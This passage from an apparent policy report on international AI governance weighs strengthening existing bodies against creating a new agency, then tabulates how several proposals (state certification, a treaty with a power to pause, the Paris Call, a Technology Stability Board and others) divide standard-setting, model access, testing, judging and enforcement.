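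Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) conclude that governments should strengthen and connect the bodies they already have, because states are rivals and many international institutions are in poor condition. The experience of 2026 supports this proposal, though it is less inspiring than an atomic energy agency for AI. The existing network has found real errors in its members' tests, while leaders have yet to agree on what a new institution would do. However, the network cannot obtain any model that a company or government wants to withhold.

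The table shows who would perform each task. The entry for the Technology Stability Board assumes that it would follow the financial one.

| Proposal | Setting the standard | Obtaining access | Running tests | Judging results | Acting | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states (Trager and colleagues) | International | National | National | National for models, international for states | National, with trade bans on uncertified states | Yes, for members |
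| International AI Agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | International | National, with international inspections of data centres later | Mostly national | National for models, international for states | National, with a chip ban on uncertified states | Yes, for members |
| Treaty with a power to pause (*International Agreements on AI Safety*) | International | International | Audits under an international network | International | The network can pause development | Yes, for members |
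| September call | Possibly a UN institution | Companies, at governments' request | Independent evaluators | Open | States, after the institution convenes them | No |
| Paris Call | Common framework, with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Voluntary | Independent evaluators, with some results shared | National | National, with shutdown mechanisms at companies | No |
| Technology Stability Board | International recommendations | National | National | National, with reviews between members | National | No |
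| Manchester Compact | International principles and technical standards | Voluntary | Independent experts | National | National | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Partly international | National | National | National | National | No common limits on models |
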